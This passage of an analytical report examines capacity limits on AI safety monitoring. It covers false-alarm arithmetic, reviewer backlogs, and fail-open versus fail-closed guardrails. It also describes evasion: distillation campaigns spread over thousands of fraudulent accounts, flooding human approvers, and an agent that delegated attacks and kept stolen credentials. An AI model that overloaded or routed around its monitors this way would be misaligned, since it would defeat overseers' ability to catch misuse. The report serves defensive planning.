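Some services, including the system that looks up internet addresses, often use a protocol without a handshake, so the detector can't apply the same test. Patton and colleagues suggested requiring several signs of an attack before raising an alarm there. Someone can also still trigger false alarms by completing real connections, though this takes more work and usually reveals an address that the operator can block.

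### Which lessons carry over to language-model checks

Planning for the worst case also applies to AI checks, although the computation they need usually varies much less. A classifier that reads a text and produces a score does roughly the same amount of computation for any two texts of the same length, so it has no equivalent of the 1.5-million-fold difference in Snort. Length and escalation still matter, but even escalating everything in Anthropic's probe cascade would multiply the computation by only about 18. A check that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict could take much longer on some texts than others unless the developer limits the length of that reasoning.

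The balance of resources between attacker and defender is also different. At Snort's average speed in the 2006 study, inspecting a full-sized packet of 1,500 bytes took about 31 microseconds, while sending one took almost no effort. A language model uses far more computation to answer a request than an efficient check uses to examine it. Someone trying to overload such checks would usually have to pay for the answers, and might reach the service's rate limit first.

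Human review is the main exception, because a request that costs the sender a fraction of a cent can produce a flag that takes a reviewer several minutes to assess. The experience with false alarms therefore applies more directly to review queues than to automated classifiers.

Unlike the operators of passive detectors, AI developers can also pause or withhold one answer while a check finishes, without cutting off everyone else. Checks on stored logs can't do this, and they fail open much as a passive detector does. But while a network detector usually loses a dropped packet for good, an AI developer can return to an unchecked conversation for as long as the company keeps the record, so a backlog of a few hours need not leave a permanent gap.

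Snort raised no alerts during the live test, and an AI safety check that has fallen behind may also produce fewer alerts because it has examined less. Developers therefore need to record how many requests went unchecked as well as how many the check flagged.

Accounts can do part of what the handshake does in a network. Most AI requests come from an account, so a developer can group flags by account and limit how much checking capacity each one uses. This protection is weaker when accounts are easy to create or steal. Automatic penalties need care because a business may send requests from thousands of customers through one account, and closing it would punish all of them for one person's behaviour.

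Dharmapurikar and Paxson's approach lets a defender estimate how much protection a per-account limit provides. Suppose the expensive check in a cascade can handle 60,000 exchanges an hour, ordinary traffic uses 40,000, and no account may use more than 100. An attacker would need 200 accounts to use up the remaining capacity. At $5 each, they would cost $1,000, which may not deter a determined attacker. If new accounts were limited to ten of these checks an hour, the attacker would need 2,000 of them, costing $10,000.

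## What happens when alerts arrive faster than people can review them?

People who review flagged exchanges spend most of their time on harmless ones, because real harm is rare.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its alerts are correct.

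The share of exchanges that are harmful to begin with is called the base rate, and forgetting to take it into account is the base-rate fallacy. If the base rate is π, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f, the share of alerts that are real is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The table shows how this share responds to changes in the example.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
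|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Classifier catches every harmful exchange | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Harmful exchanges become ten times as common | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Somebody triggers 1,000 extra harmless flags | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |

Cutting false positives tenfold helps the reviewers a great deal, but perfect detection barely helps them. The fourth row shows that the same classifier looks far better when harm is more common, so tests can overstate how well it will work in use. On a test set in which half the exchanges were harmful, 99.9% of its alerts would be real.

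Grouping flags by account, as Anthropic does with its self-assessment flags, can reduce the number of alerts people have to review. Suppose the million exchanges come from 50,000 accounts that send 20 each, and reviewers look only at accounts with three or more flags in a day. If false positives were independent, about one innocent account across the whole service would reach three flags every 18 days. They are not independent, since a toxicology lecturer may trigger the same false positive repeatedly in one afternoon. The rule would also miss an attacker who needs only one answer.

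### What false alarms do to reviewers

Axelsson (2000) applied the same arithmetic to intrusion detection, using the example of a small network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it produced 100 false alarms a day, at most two alarms in 102 would be real, or about 2%.

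One security officer might just manage to investigate 102 alarms a day. Axelsson worried that the officer would stop believing the alarms and learn to ignore them all, even with enough time to investigate each one. Fatigue is therefore a separate problem from lack of capacity, and hiring more reviewers doesn't necessarily solve it.

Axelsson knew of no experiments on alert fatigue in computer security, and relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Full-time reviewers may tolerate more false alarms than Axelsson's security officer, who probably had other duties. *FAA Framework* (2025), which proposes using language models to automate much of card fraud investigation, also lists alert fatigue among investigators' main difficulties. The complaint is common,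 but the evidence for the 50% figure is too indirect for AI review teams to use it as a target.

### How backlogs grow

Even reviewers who never tire can fall behind. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and a single reviewer completes them at an average rate of μ an hour while busy. The average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

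1 / (μ − λ)

The table applies this to a capacity of 100 cases an hour.

| Arrivals an hour | Average time to a finished review | Average number of unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1 |
| 80 | 3 minutes | 4 |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 hour | 99 |

Going from 90 arrivals to 99 adds 10% to the work but makes the average time ten times as long, because cases arrive unevenly and a team with almost no spare time can't catch up after a busy spell. The pattern is much the same for ten reviewers who each take six minutes a case on average, with average times of about 10 minutes at 90 arrivals and 64 minutes at 99.

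The formula stops working once arrivals reach capacity, because there is then no stable average. At 110 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by about 10 cases an hour, or 240 a day, while the excess lasts. Reviewing the highest-risk cases first, or dividing reviews among types of alert, changes which cases wait but doesn't reduce the backlog.

A short flood can therefore cause a long delay. Suppose a team can review 100 cases an hour, and arrivals rise to 200 an hour for five hours, leaving about 500 cases unreviewed. If arrivals then return to their usual 90 an hour, the team can clear only 10 cases an hour from the backlog and needs about 50 hours to catch up. If the usual rate were 50 an hour, it would need about 10 hours. Surges can also come from many people who aren't trying to overwhelm reviewers, as when users kept uploading copies of the 2019 Christchurch attack video.

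Spare capacity keeps delays short and lets a team recover from a backlog, even though it looks wasteful on an ordinary day. *PixSim* (2026), an open-source simulator of fraud in instant payments, sets its alert threshold to keep about five analysts busy and gives the simulated bank a team of six. One scenario halves the team to three, which is enough to handle only about 60% of the alerts. Analysts take alerts in order of arrival, and an alert can expire if nobody resolves it in time.

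The simulator also allows for mistakes by analysts. It assumes they stop 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of the scams in which the victim was tricked into authorising the payment. The median review time of six minutes is also an assumption, for which the designers found no public source. A developer planning a review team would do better to time its own reviewers than to borrow such figures.

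### What card-fraud teams do with a few reviews a day

Banks have long had far more suspicious payments than their staff can investigate. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on one in daily use at a payments company. Automatic rules first reject clearly fraudulent payments. A classifier then scores the payments that went through, and investigators telephone the cardholders about the riskiest ones. If they confirm a fraud, they block the card and check its other recent payments.

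The researchers and the company agreed to assume that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The larger dataset covered more than 54 million payments over ten months, or roughly 180,000 a day, and about 0.2% of them were fraudulent. The researchers argued that the most useful measure of a fraud classifier is the share of checked cards that are fraudulent. If 40 of the 100 checked cards are fraudulent, the classifier scores 40%. If only 50 cards were fraudulent that day, the highest possible score was 50%, so the classifier achieved 80% of what was possible.

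By this measure, the classifier that ranked all payments best was not the best at choosing 100 cards. A classifier trained only on recent investigations was by far the worst at ranking payments overall, yet it picked out fraudulent cards better than classifiers trained on older data or on a mixture of old and recent data. The best practical results came from training separate classifiers on the investigators' findings and on older payments, then combining their scores. An AI developer whose reviewers read a few hundred flags a day should likewise judge its classifier on those few hundred.

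Reviews also keep the classifier up to date. Investigators' findings are the bank's only quick source of information about which payments were fraudulent. Otherwise, it has to wait for customers to complain, or for enough time to pass without a complaint. Detection improved when the researchers assumed that investigators could check more than 100 cards a day, and they suggest companies could weigh this improvement against the cost of hiring. Conversely, a team that spends its day on harmless alerts should confirm fewer frauds, leaving the classifier with less to learn from when fraudsters change their methods.

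Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubted that investigators would agree to check apparently genuine payments just to improve the classifier, since each check takes the place of one on a riskier payment. They also thought investigators might start ignoring alerts after too many false ones. Random reviews of low-scoring exchanges, which help an AI developer find what its scores miss, have the same drawbacks. Reviewers may skip them when the queue is long unless the developer sets aside time for them.

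Some banks reduce the load by asking the customer first. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes systems that send most alerts to the customer's phone and pass them to specialists only if the customer doesn't reply. When the specialists can't keep up, the bank drops the remaining alerts or sometimes adds them to a backlog. An AI company can't use this method against misuse, because the customer is often the person suspected of it.

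### When too many reports come from honest senders

Caution can also produce too many alerts. Banks in many countries must tell the authorities about transactions that may involve money laundering, and face penalties if they don't. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled what happens when those penalties are very high.

In the model, a bank monitors transactions and decides which to report, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if it later uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but it doesn't fine the bank for reporting an innocent customer. The reports are too brief to convey how suspicious the bank was, so the government knows only whether the bank filed one.

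Suppose that 1% of transactions are money laundering and that the bank's judgment is right 95% of the time. If the bank reports only transactions that look suspicious, about 16% of its reports involve real laundering. If it reports everything, the figure falls to 1%, the same as for all transactions, so the government learns nothing about which ones to investigate.

The bank will report everything if doing so costs less than risking the fines. With the same numbers, a transaction that looks innocent has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being laundering. If the government would uncover a tenth of unreported laundering and each report costs the bank $50, the bank gains by reporting even innocent-looking transactions once the fine exceeds about $940,000. In the model, raising fines from a low level therefore increases successful prosecutions at first, because banks start to monitor and report, but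 raising fines too far reduces them again. Takáts proposed lower fines, a fee for each report, or a period free of fines for banks with a good record.

American data up to 2004 fitted this account. Fines rose steeply and banks filed more reports every year, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects the reports, warned of "defensive filing" by banks that reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious. But these are national trends over less than a decade, and the number of prosecutions also depends on prosecutors' priorities.

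*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) provides contrary evidence from Italy. It uses confidential data to study how banks' reporting changed after official inspections. Banks filed more reports after inspections, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This finding is compatible with Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting until it becomes excessive. The Italian banks may not have reached that point.

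The number of reports has continued to grow. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million suspicious activity reports for the year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. The Dutch authorities received almost 3.5 million reports of unusual transactions in 2024, up from 2.3 million in 2023, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025). Europol, the EU's police agency, found that banks reported a million suspicious transactions in 2014 and that authorities investigated only 10% of them, according to OCCRP's *Europol Urges EU Financial Agencies to Enhance Money Laundering Investigations*.

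The other reports can still be useful years later, when their subjects come under suspicion for another reason. American agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in the 2025 fiscal year. In 88.6% of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened that year, the main subject appeared in at least one report of some kind, though this doesn't prove that the reports helped. Only about 10% of the investigations began with a suspicious activity report. Investigators evidently use the reports much more as a searchable archive than as a stream of alerts.

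Unread safety flags could be useful in the same way if an AI developer keeps them and can search them by account, but they do not stop harm that happens before someone reads them.

An outdated threshold can also make reports pile up. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not, and the government hasn't adjusted that limit for inflation since setting it in 1972. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office calculated that the limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation, and that an adjusted limit would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% each year since 2014. Between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of these reports through FinCEN's main portal. A fixed threshold for flagging AI conversations could similarly produce more flags every year, simply because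 people use the service more.

FinCEN proposed an overhaul of banks' anti-money-laundering controls in April 2026. Treasury officials said the existing system too often judged success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*.

These figures show that a queue can fill up because of the incentives of the people who supply it. They don't measure how often attackers flood review teams, since none of these banks was trying to exhaust the authorities. A developer that blames its classifier team for every missed case and never for a false alarm gives that team the same incentive as the banks to flag too much. Counting each team's flags against a shared allowance of reviewer hours would have much the same effect as Takáts's reporting fee.

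### Flooding one person with requests

Some attackers use floods to distract the customer or employee who is supposed to notice a fraud. A thief who has broken into a bank account may bury the bank's warning under unrelated email. A denial-of-service attack, which overloads a website with traffic, may keep a bank's staff busy while money leaves an account. A bank can limit the damage by holding unusual transfers until the customer confirms them through a separate channel, and by keeping its fraud team working while engineers restore the website.

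Attackers have caused well-documented harm with repeated login prompts. Many organisations use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires proof of identity besides a password. In one common form, the user presses "approve" on a phone notification. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warns of "push bombing", in which someone who already has the password triggers prompt after prompt. The user may approve one by accident, out of annoyance, or because they think it is genuine.

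Each prompt is in effect a case that the user reviews alone, and one wrong approval is enough to let the attacker in. If a user wrongly approved 1% of prompts, independently each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be about 5% after five prompts and 63% after 100. Growing annoyance could raise that chance further. Limiting the number of prompts would therefore help, even if users became no more careful.

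Uber, the ride-hailing company, suffered such an attack in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought a contractor's password after malware infected the contractor's own device. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. These requests blocked the attacker until the contractor accepted one.

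The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and gained wider access to internal tools, including the company's Slack. Uber reported that the attacker downloaded some internal messages and information from an invoicing tool. Its investigation had so far found no sign that the attacker reached the systems behind its apps or the databases of sensitive customer information. Uber took some internal tools offline, made employees log in again and began to tighten its authentication rules.

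CISA recommends number matching for organisations that still rely on approval prompts. The login screen displays a number, and the user has to type it into the app on their phone. Somebody who isn't trying to log in doesn't have the number, so they can no longer grant access by pressing a button out of irritation. Sending more prompts becomes largely pointless, because each has its own number. The fact sheet explains this reasoning but doesn't measure how many break-ins the change prevents.

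As SecurityWeek noted in its summary of the agency's advice, number matching resists push bombing but not phishing, in which an attacker tricks the user into giving away login details. The agency therefore treats number matching as an interim measure and urges organisations to adopt login methods that also resist phishing.

CISA also advises organisations to investigate prompts that users deny and to train staff to report unexpected ones. A prompt appears only after somebody has entered the correct password, so a denied prompt may mean the password has been stolen. The security team can then reset the password to stop the prompts, instead of relying on the user to keep refusing them.

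## Has this been seen against AI safety checks?

As of 5 December 2026, none of the confirmed incidents described below shows an attacker deliberately using up the capacity of an AI safety check. The attackers mostly spread their misuse over many requests and accounts, so a check could examine every exchange and still miss the harm. The evidence that an attacker could use up a check's capacity comes from laboratory findings and security experts' warnings. All the confirmed incidents come from Anthropic's reports on its own service, so they can't show what has happened at other developers.

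### Confirmed incidents: misuse spread over many accounts

The largest cases involve distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using the answers to train their own models.

One typical prompt read like an ordinary request for careful data analysis. The pattern became clear only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

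The labs reached Claude through commercial resellers, who replaced each account Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Investigators had to look beyond the text of the requests to connect the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times.

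Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Anthropic attributes the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

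| Campaign | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | Over 16 million in total | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | More than 3,500 | About 850 a day |
| Moonshot's relayed requests | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 a day |

The averages show why a limit on each account helps only partly. Alibaba's accounts were busy enough to stand out, but if Moonshot spread its requests evenly over all its accounts, each sent about as many as a casual user might. Keeping use that low takes many more accounts, however. At six requests a day per account, Alibaba would have needed about 500,000 to reach its peak volume.

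These campaigns got around checks that look at one exchange at a time, but they don't appear to have been attempts to overload anything. The operators wanted as many good answers as possible, so they had reason to keep the service running smoothly. Some also used deception. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests to test different ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Better classifiers can help against that, and thousands of rejected requests are a warning sign.

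Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. None of the three labs named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Other confirmed cases in the September report were also hard to recognise from single exchanges. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and the deception wasn't visible in any one exchange. In another case, criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

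The confirmed case closest to evading a monitoring budget involves zero data retention, an arrangement under which a developer doesn't keep a customer's conversations. Checks during the conversation still apply, but nobody can review it later. Anthropic lists abuse of this arrangement among the ways researchers linked to certain states evaded its controls while doing biological work with possible military uses.

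### New safeguards for patterns across requests

Anthropic has drawn the same conclusion about checks on single exchanges. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), it wrote that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it at once is "not sufficient", because the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. It gave this as the reason it retains traffic for 30 days.

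Use of a stolen access key is hard to detect because each request looks ordinary on its own, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A developer has to notice a change in behaviour over time.

Many banks, law firms and hospitals can't easily let an AI company store their conversations. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November, keeps them in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic's or the cloud provider's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system can also detect AI agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database. She cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations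 in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it sends a case to the customer's security team. Anthropic's employees don't review the conversations. This moves the human part of the monitoring budget to the customer, whose staff probably have many other alerts to handle. The case contains no prompts or responses, so reviewers have to spend time looking up the stored conversations to find out what happened.

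Sending cases to the customer should work well if the culprit is a thief, a dishonest employee or a malfunctioning agent. It will help less if the organisation itself is misusing the model, which may be one reason Anthropic offers the arrangement only to eligible organisations. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's article gives a detection rate or a false positive count, so we can't yet tell how much misuse the new safeguards find.

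### Laboratory findings

Laboratory tests show what is possible under chosen conditions, not how often it happens. The drop in guard models' accuracy on long text is a laboratory result, because researchers made those inputs themselves. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that guardrails that reason at length could be slowed by up to 148 times.

### Warnings

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used advice on software security, has warned that attackers can overload both human reviewers and computers. Its guide to 17 threats facing AI agents, *Agentic AI* (2025), includes "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in which attackers send reviewers so many requests for a decision, or such complicated ones, that the reviewers start approving them without proper scrutiny. OWASP considers the danger greatest when many agents work together, because they can produce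 decisions faster than people can review them.

A second threat in the guide, "Resource Overload", covers attacks that exhaust an agent's computing power, memory or outside services. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attack overloads an AI security system, which then detects real threats too late. OWASP argues that agents are more exposed than chatbots because they can start tasks and additional processes without direct human oversight.

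The guide gives only generic scenarios for these two threats, although it cites real events for some others, such as the destructive instructions that an attacker inserted into Amazon's Q coding assistant. This suggests that its writers had no good public example in December 2025, though they may not have looked for one.

OWASP recommends that developers put the riskiest decisions first, automate low-risk approvals, limit how many requests each reviewer receives and share the work among reviewers. It also advises them to look for high-risk actions that a reviewer first refused and later approved under suspicious circumstances. Such a reversal may mean that repeated requests wore the reviewer down, as happened to the Uber contractor. Automating low-risk approvals saves the most time, but it makes the risk score more important because no person sees a dangerous action that is wrongly scored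 as low-risk.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users make excessive, uncontrolled use of a language model, which can lead to outages, ruinous bills and copying of the model. The distillation campaigns are therefore confirmed cases of unbounded consumption, though it isn't confirmed that they exhausted a safety check. OWASP's remedies include limits on input size, quotas for each user, time-outs and a cap on queued actions. OWASP also advises designers to keep part of a system working under heavy load, but doesn't specify whether that part should include the safety checks.

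Unbounded consumption rose from tenth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications to sixth on the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, though these rankings aren't counts of incidents.

### Why the lack of incidents is weak evidence

It is hard to tell when a check has exhausted its budget. A sudden rise in flags may have an innocent cause, and a check that has fallen behind may stop raising flags, as Snort did when it was overloaded.

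Published threat reports can't fill this gap because they only describe misuse that somebody detected. Anthropic studied 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it had banned all of them, so the sample excludes any attacker who escaped notice. The reports are also selective. Anthropic (2025) presented "several recent examples" of misuse, including a romance-scam bot and an online shop for stolen card details. The company chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were especially notable or new.

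Developers have good reasons not to disclose that a check ran out of capacity, since doing so could embarrass the company and show other attackers what to target. Anthropic published only a small sample of the techniques that labs had used to extract Claude's reasoning.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer notices 10% of successful attempts to exhaust a check and discloses 20% of those it notices. Each successful attempt then has a 2% chance of becoming public. If ten had succeeded, there would still be about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that none had become public. If 100 had succeeded, the chance would fall to about 13%. On these assumptions, the lack of public reports is good evidence against hundreds of successful attacks but almost no evidence against a handful.

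Another, less worrying explanation is that attackers who can buy thousands of accounts or steal a customer's key may have no need to overload a check. They can avoid the attention that flooding attracts by sending requests that look ordinary.

### Have cheap checks solved the problem?

Running checks that take little computation on all traffic seems to have largely removed the problem, at least for a large developer's automated checks on ordinary chats. The production version of Constitutional Classifiers++ checks every exchange for about 1% more computation, and the extra work is capped even during a flood of suspicious requests.

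Checking every exchange covers all the traffic, but it is a less convincing defence against misuse spread over many conversations. The distillation campaigns show that the harm may lie in the combination of exchanges. To find it, a developer has to store records, compare accounts and have investigators follow up the results, all of which uses up the monitoring budget, especially the investigators' time.

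The other reading is that long-running agents and human approval steps bring the problem back. An agent may take hundreds of actions on one task and read material from strangers. A company that builds agents on somebody else's model usually can't read the model's activations, so it can't use the kind of check that takes the least compute. It may instead run a slower, separate guardrail before each action and ask a person to approve the risky ones.

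Approvals add up quickly, even without an attacker. If one person supervises 20 agents and each asks for approval ten times an hour, that person has 18 seconds for each decision, with no breaks. Automating nine out of ten approvals would raise this to three minutes, but doubling the number of agents would then cut it to 90 seconds.

The evidence for this second reading comes from laboratory results, OWASP's warnings and experience with older systems such as login prompts, so nobody can yet say how common the problem is. But it indicates that approval queues and slow guardrails around agents are weaker points than lightweight classifiers that read every chat, so they are more likely to be the target if a developer does confirm a deliberate attempt to exhaust a safety check.

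## Should traffic pass or stop when the checks cannot keep up?

Even a well-planned system will sometimes receive more traffic than its checks can handle, or lose a check to a software fault. The developer then has to choose between letting unchecked traffic through (failing open), which exposes people to whatever the check would have caught, and stopping it (failing closed), which cuts off legitimate users.

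### Comparing the expected losses

Suppose that a share π of the unchecked exchanges are harmful, that each of these does an average harm H if it goes through, and that blocking a legitimate exchange costs B. Failing open then costs πH per exchange on average, and failing closed costs (1 − π)B. Failing closed is better when

πH > (1 − π)B

The check's accuracy doesn't matter here, because the check isn't running in either case. Other safeguards do affect H, which is lower if the model has learned to refuse most harmful requests by itself.

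Suppose a check fails for ten minutes, during which 10,000 exchanges arrive. One is harmful, and blocking each legitimate exchange costs ten cents in lost business and wasted time.

| What the harmful request is for | Average harm if it goes through | Loss from failing open | Loss from failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | $5 | $5 | $1,000 |
| Fraud | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Breaking into a company's network | $20,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
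| A weapon capable of mass killing | $10 million | $10 million | $1,000 |

The developer should fail open for spam and fraud, and fail closed for the other two. The answer changes at about $1,000 of harm.

The table assumes that harmful requests are no more common during the failure than at other times. That is reasonable for a software fault but not for a failure an attacker caused. If ten of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the break-even point would fall to about $100, and the developer should fail closed for fraud too.

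The loss from blocking a request also varies. A student can usually try again later, but a hospital that relies on a model to summarise emergency notes may lose far more than ten cents. Blocked requests cost the developer and its customers money, while much of the harm from misuse falls on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will let unchecked requests through too often.

### Hosted models that fail open

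Microsoft runs classifiers on prompts and answers for the models it hosts. If this filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* as it stood on 26 April 2026. Microsoft used almost the same words in November 2025.

The unfiltered answer arrives with the code for a successful request but also with the error notice "The contents are not filtered". A customer's software can look for this notice and then withhold the answer, run another check, try again, or show the answer and keep a record for later review. Microsoft recommends looking for the notice, but a customer who doesn't will see what appears to be an ordinary answer.

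Even a customer who looks for the notice may miss it. In January 2024, a user of OpenAI's developer forum posted a response of this kind under the title *GPT-4 content_filter_error*. The notice was in the field "content_filter_result", while a second field, "content_filter_results", was empty. Software that checked only the second field would have found no error in that response. Microsoft's documentation used the first name in November 2025 and the second in April 2026. Customers should test that their software recognises the notice.

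The four main categories in Microsoft's filter are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A single unfiltered answer in these categories will often do limited harm, so failing open is easier to defend here than for biological weapons. Self-harm is a harder case, because one answer could matter a great deal to someone in crisis.

Google has made a similar choice for Gemini models on its Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explained in October 2026 that the platform lets requests through unscreened if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. The platform still reports permission and quota problems when the customer has chosen to block violations. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing software company Promptfoo, warns that a normal answer therefore doesn't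 prove that screening took place. It advises customers to turn on logging and count skipped checks separately from clean results.

OpenAI's guardrails library, a set of ready-made checks for applications, lets developers choose what happens when a check can't run. By default, the library reports that the check found no violation. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this mode "Fail-Safe", although it fails open. In the optional "Fail-Secure" mode, the library raises an error instead, which the developer's software has to handle.

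### Checking before or after the user sees the text

A customer who wants answers to appear as the model writes them faces a smaller version of the same choice. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a default mode in which the service holds back each chunk of text until it passes a check. In asynchronous mode, the user sees each word immediately while the filter checks the text in parallel.

| | Default mode | Asynchronous mode |
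|---|---|---|
| When the user sees the text | After the filter has passed the chunk | Immediately |
| Delay from filtering | Some for each chunk | None |
| When the filter reports a violation | Before the user sees it | Within about 1,000 characters |
| Microsoft's suggested uses | Customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries | Internal development tools and writing assistants |

A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, enough for a short set of instructions. Asynchronous mode therefore fails open briefly for every answer, even when the filter is working perfectly. Microsoft advises customers who use this mode to remove harmful text from the screen once the filter flags it, but by then the user may have read or copied it. The service also reports how much of the text the filter has checked, so an application could hold back the rest when the subject is sensitive.

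Amazon's Bedrock service offers the same two modes and also checks text before release by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

### A separate policy for each kind of failure

Suricata, the intrusion detector in Tong and colleagues' experiments, lets operators choose in advance how it responds to each of six kinds of failure, according to its *Exception Policies*. Four occur when it runs out of memory while tracking connections, reassembling their data, recording flows or rejoining packet fragments. The other two occur when it cannot interpret some data or first detects a connection that is already under way.

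| Setting | What Suricata does |
|---|---|
| Drop packet | Discards the packet |
| Drop flow | Discards the packet and everything that follows in the same flow |
| Reject | Does the same and sends the sender an error message |
| Pass packet | Lets the packet through without looking for attacks, but keeps tracking the connection |
| Pass flow | Lets the whole flow through without looking for attacks, but still reassembles and logs it |
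| Bypass | Lets the flow through and stops analysing it altogether |
| Ignore | Applies no special policy |

The first three settings fail closed, and the next three fail open to different degrees. "Pass flow" leaves a log that somebody can examine later, but "bypass" doesn't.

When traffic passes through Suricata, most of these settings default to dropping the flow, or just the packet if it can't drop the flow. According to an older edition of Suricata's *Exception Policies*, the default before version 7.0 was to ignore the failure. Suricata still ignores failures by default when it only watches a copy of the traffic, because it can't block the original.

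If Suricata drops a single packet because memory is full, it may wrongly treat the rest of the flow as a connection it joined partway through and apply the policy for such connections. Dropping the whole flow avoids this error but interrupts more traffic.

Suricata also counts how often it applies each policy and records the policy in the log for the flow. If the operator has turned off every policy, it doesn't keep these counts. Developers and researchers can build a test version that simulates full memory or lost packets to see how the system fails before a real failure.

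Anthropic takes a similar approach in Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. In its auto mode, a classifier decides whether the agent may take an action without asking the user. Anthropic's *Error reference*, as of May 2026, describes three ways this classifier can fail. If the classifier is overloaded, the agent must wait and try again. If its verdict is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action. If the conversation is too long for the classifier to read, Claude Code asks the user to approve the action, or ends the run if no user is present.

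All three fail closed, but the agent can still read files, search, and edit within the user's working folder, because those actions don't need the classifier. Failing closed therefore disrupts less work than it would if every action had to wait. However, once a conversation is too long for the classifier to read, the user is asked to approve every later action that needs it, which may wear them down as repeated login prompts do. Anthropic suggests shortening the conversation so that the classifier can read it again.

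### The Christchurch videos

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast one of the attacks live on Facebook. Viewers saved the video and uploaded copies across the internet. 1News' *YouTube saw 'tens of thousands' of Christchurch attack videos uploaded* (2019) reported that YouTube received as many as one copy a second, a volume the company called unprecedented. Facebook removed 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000 got past that first check.

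YouTube's engineers quickly gave its software a digital fingerprint of the original New Zealand shooting video, so it could recognise exact copies and some simple variations. But uploaders added watermarks, resized the picture, cut out clips of two or three seconds and turned the people into animations. The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, describes how tens of thousands of variations defeated the matching system.

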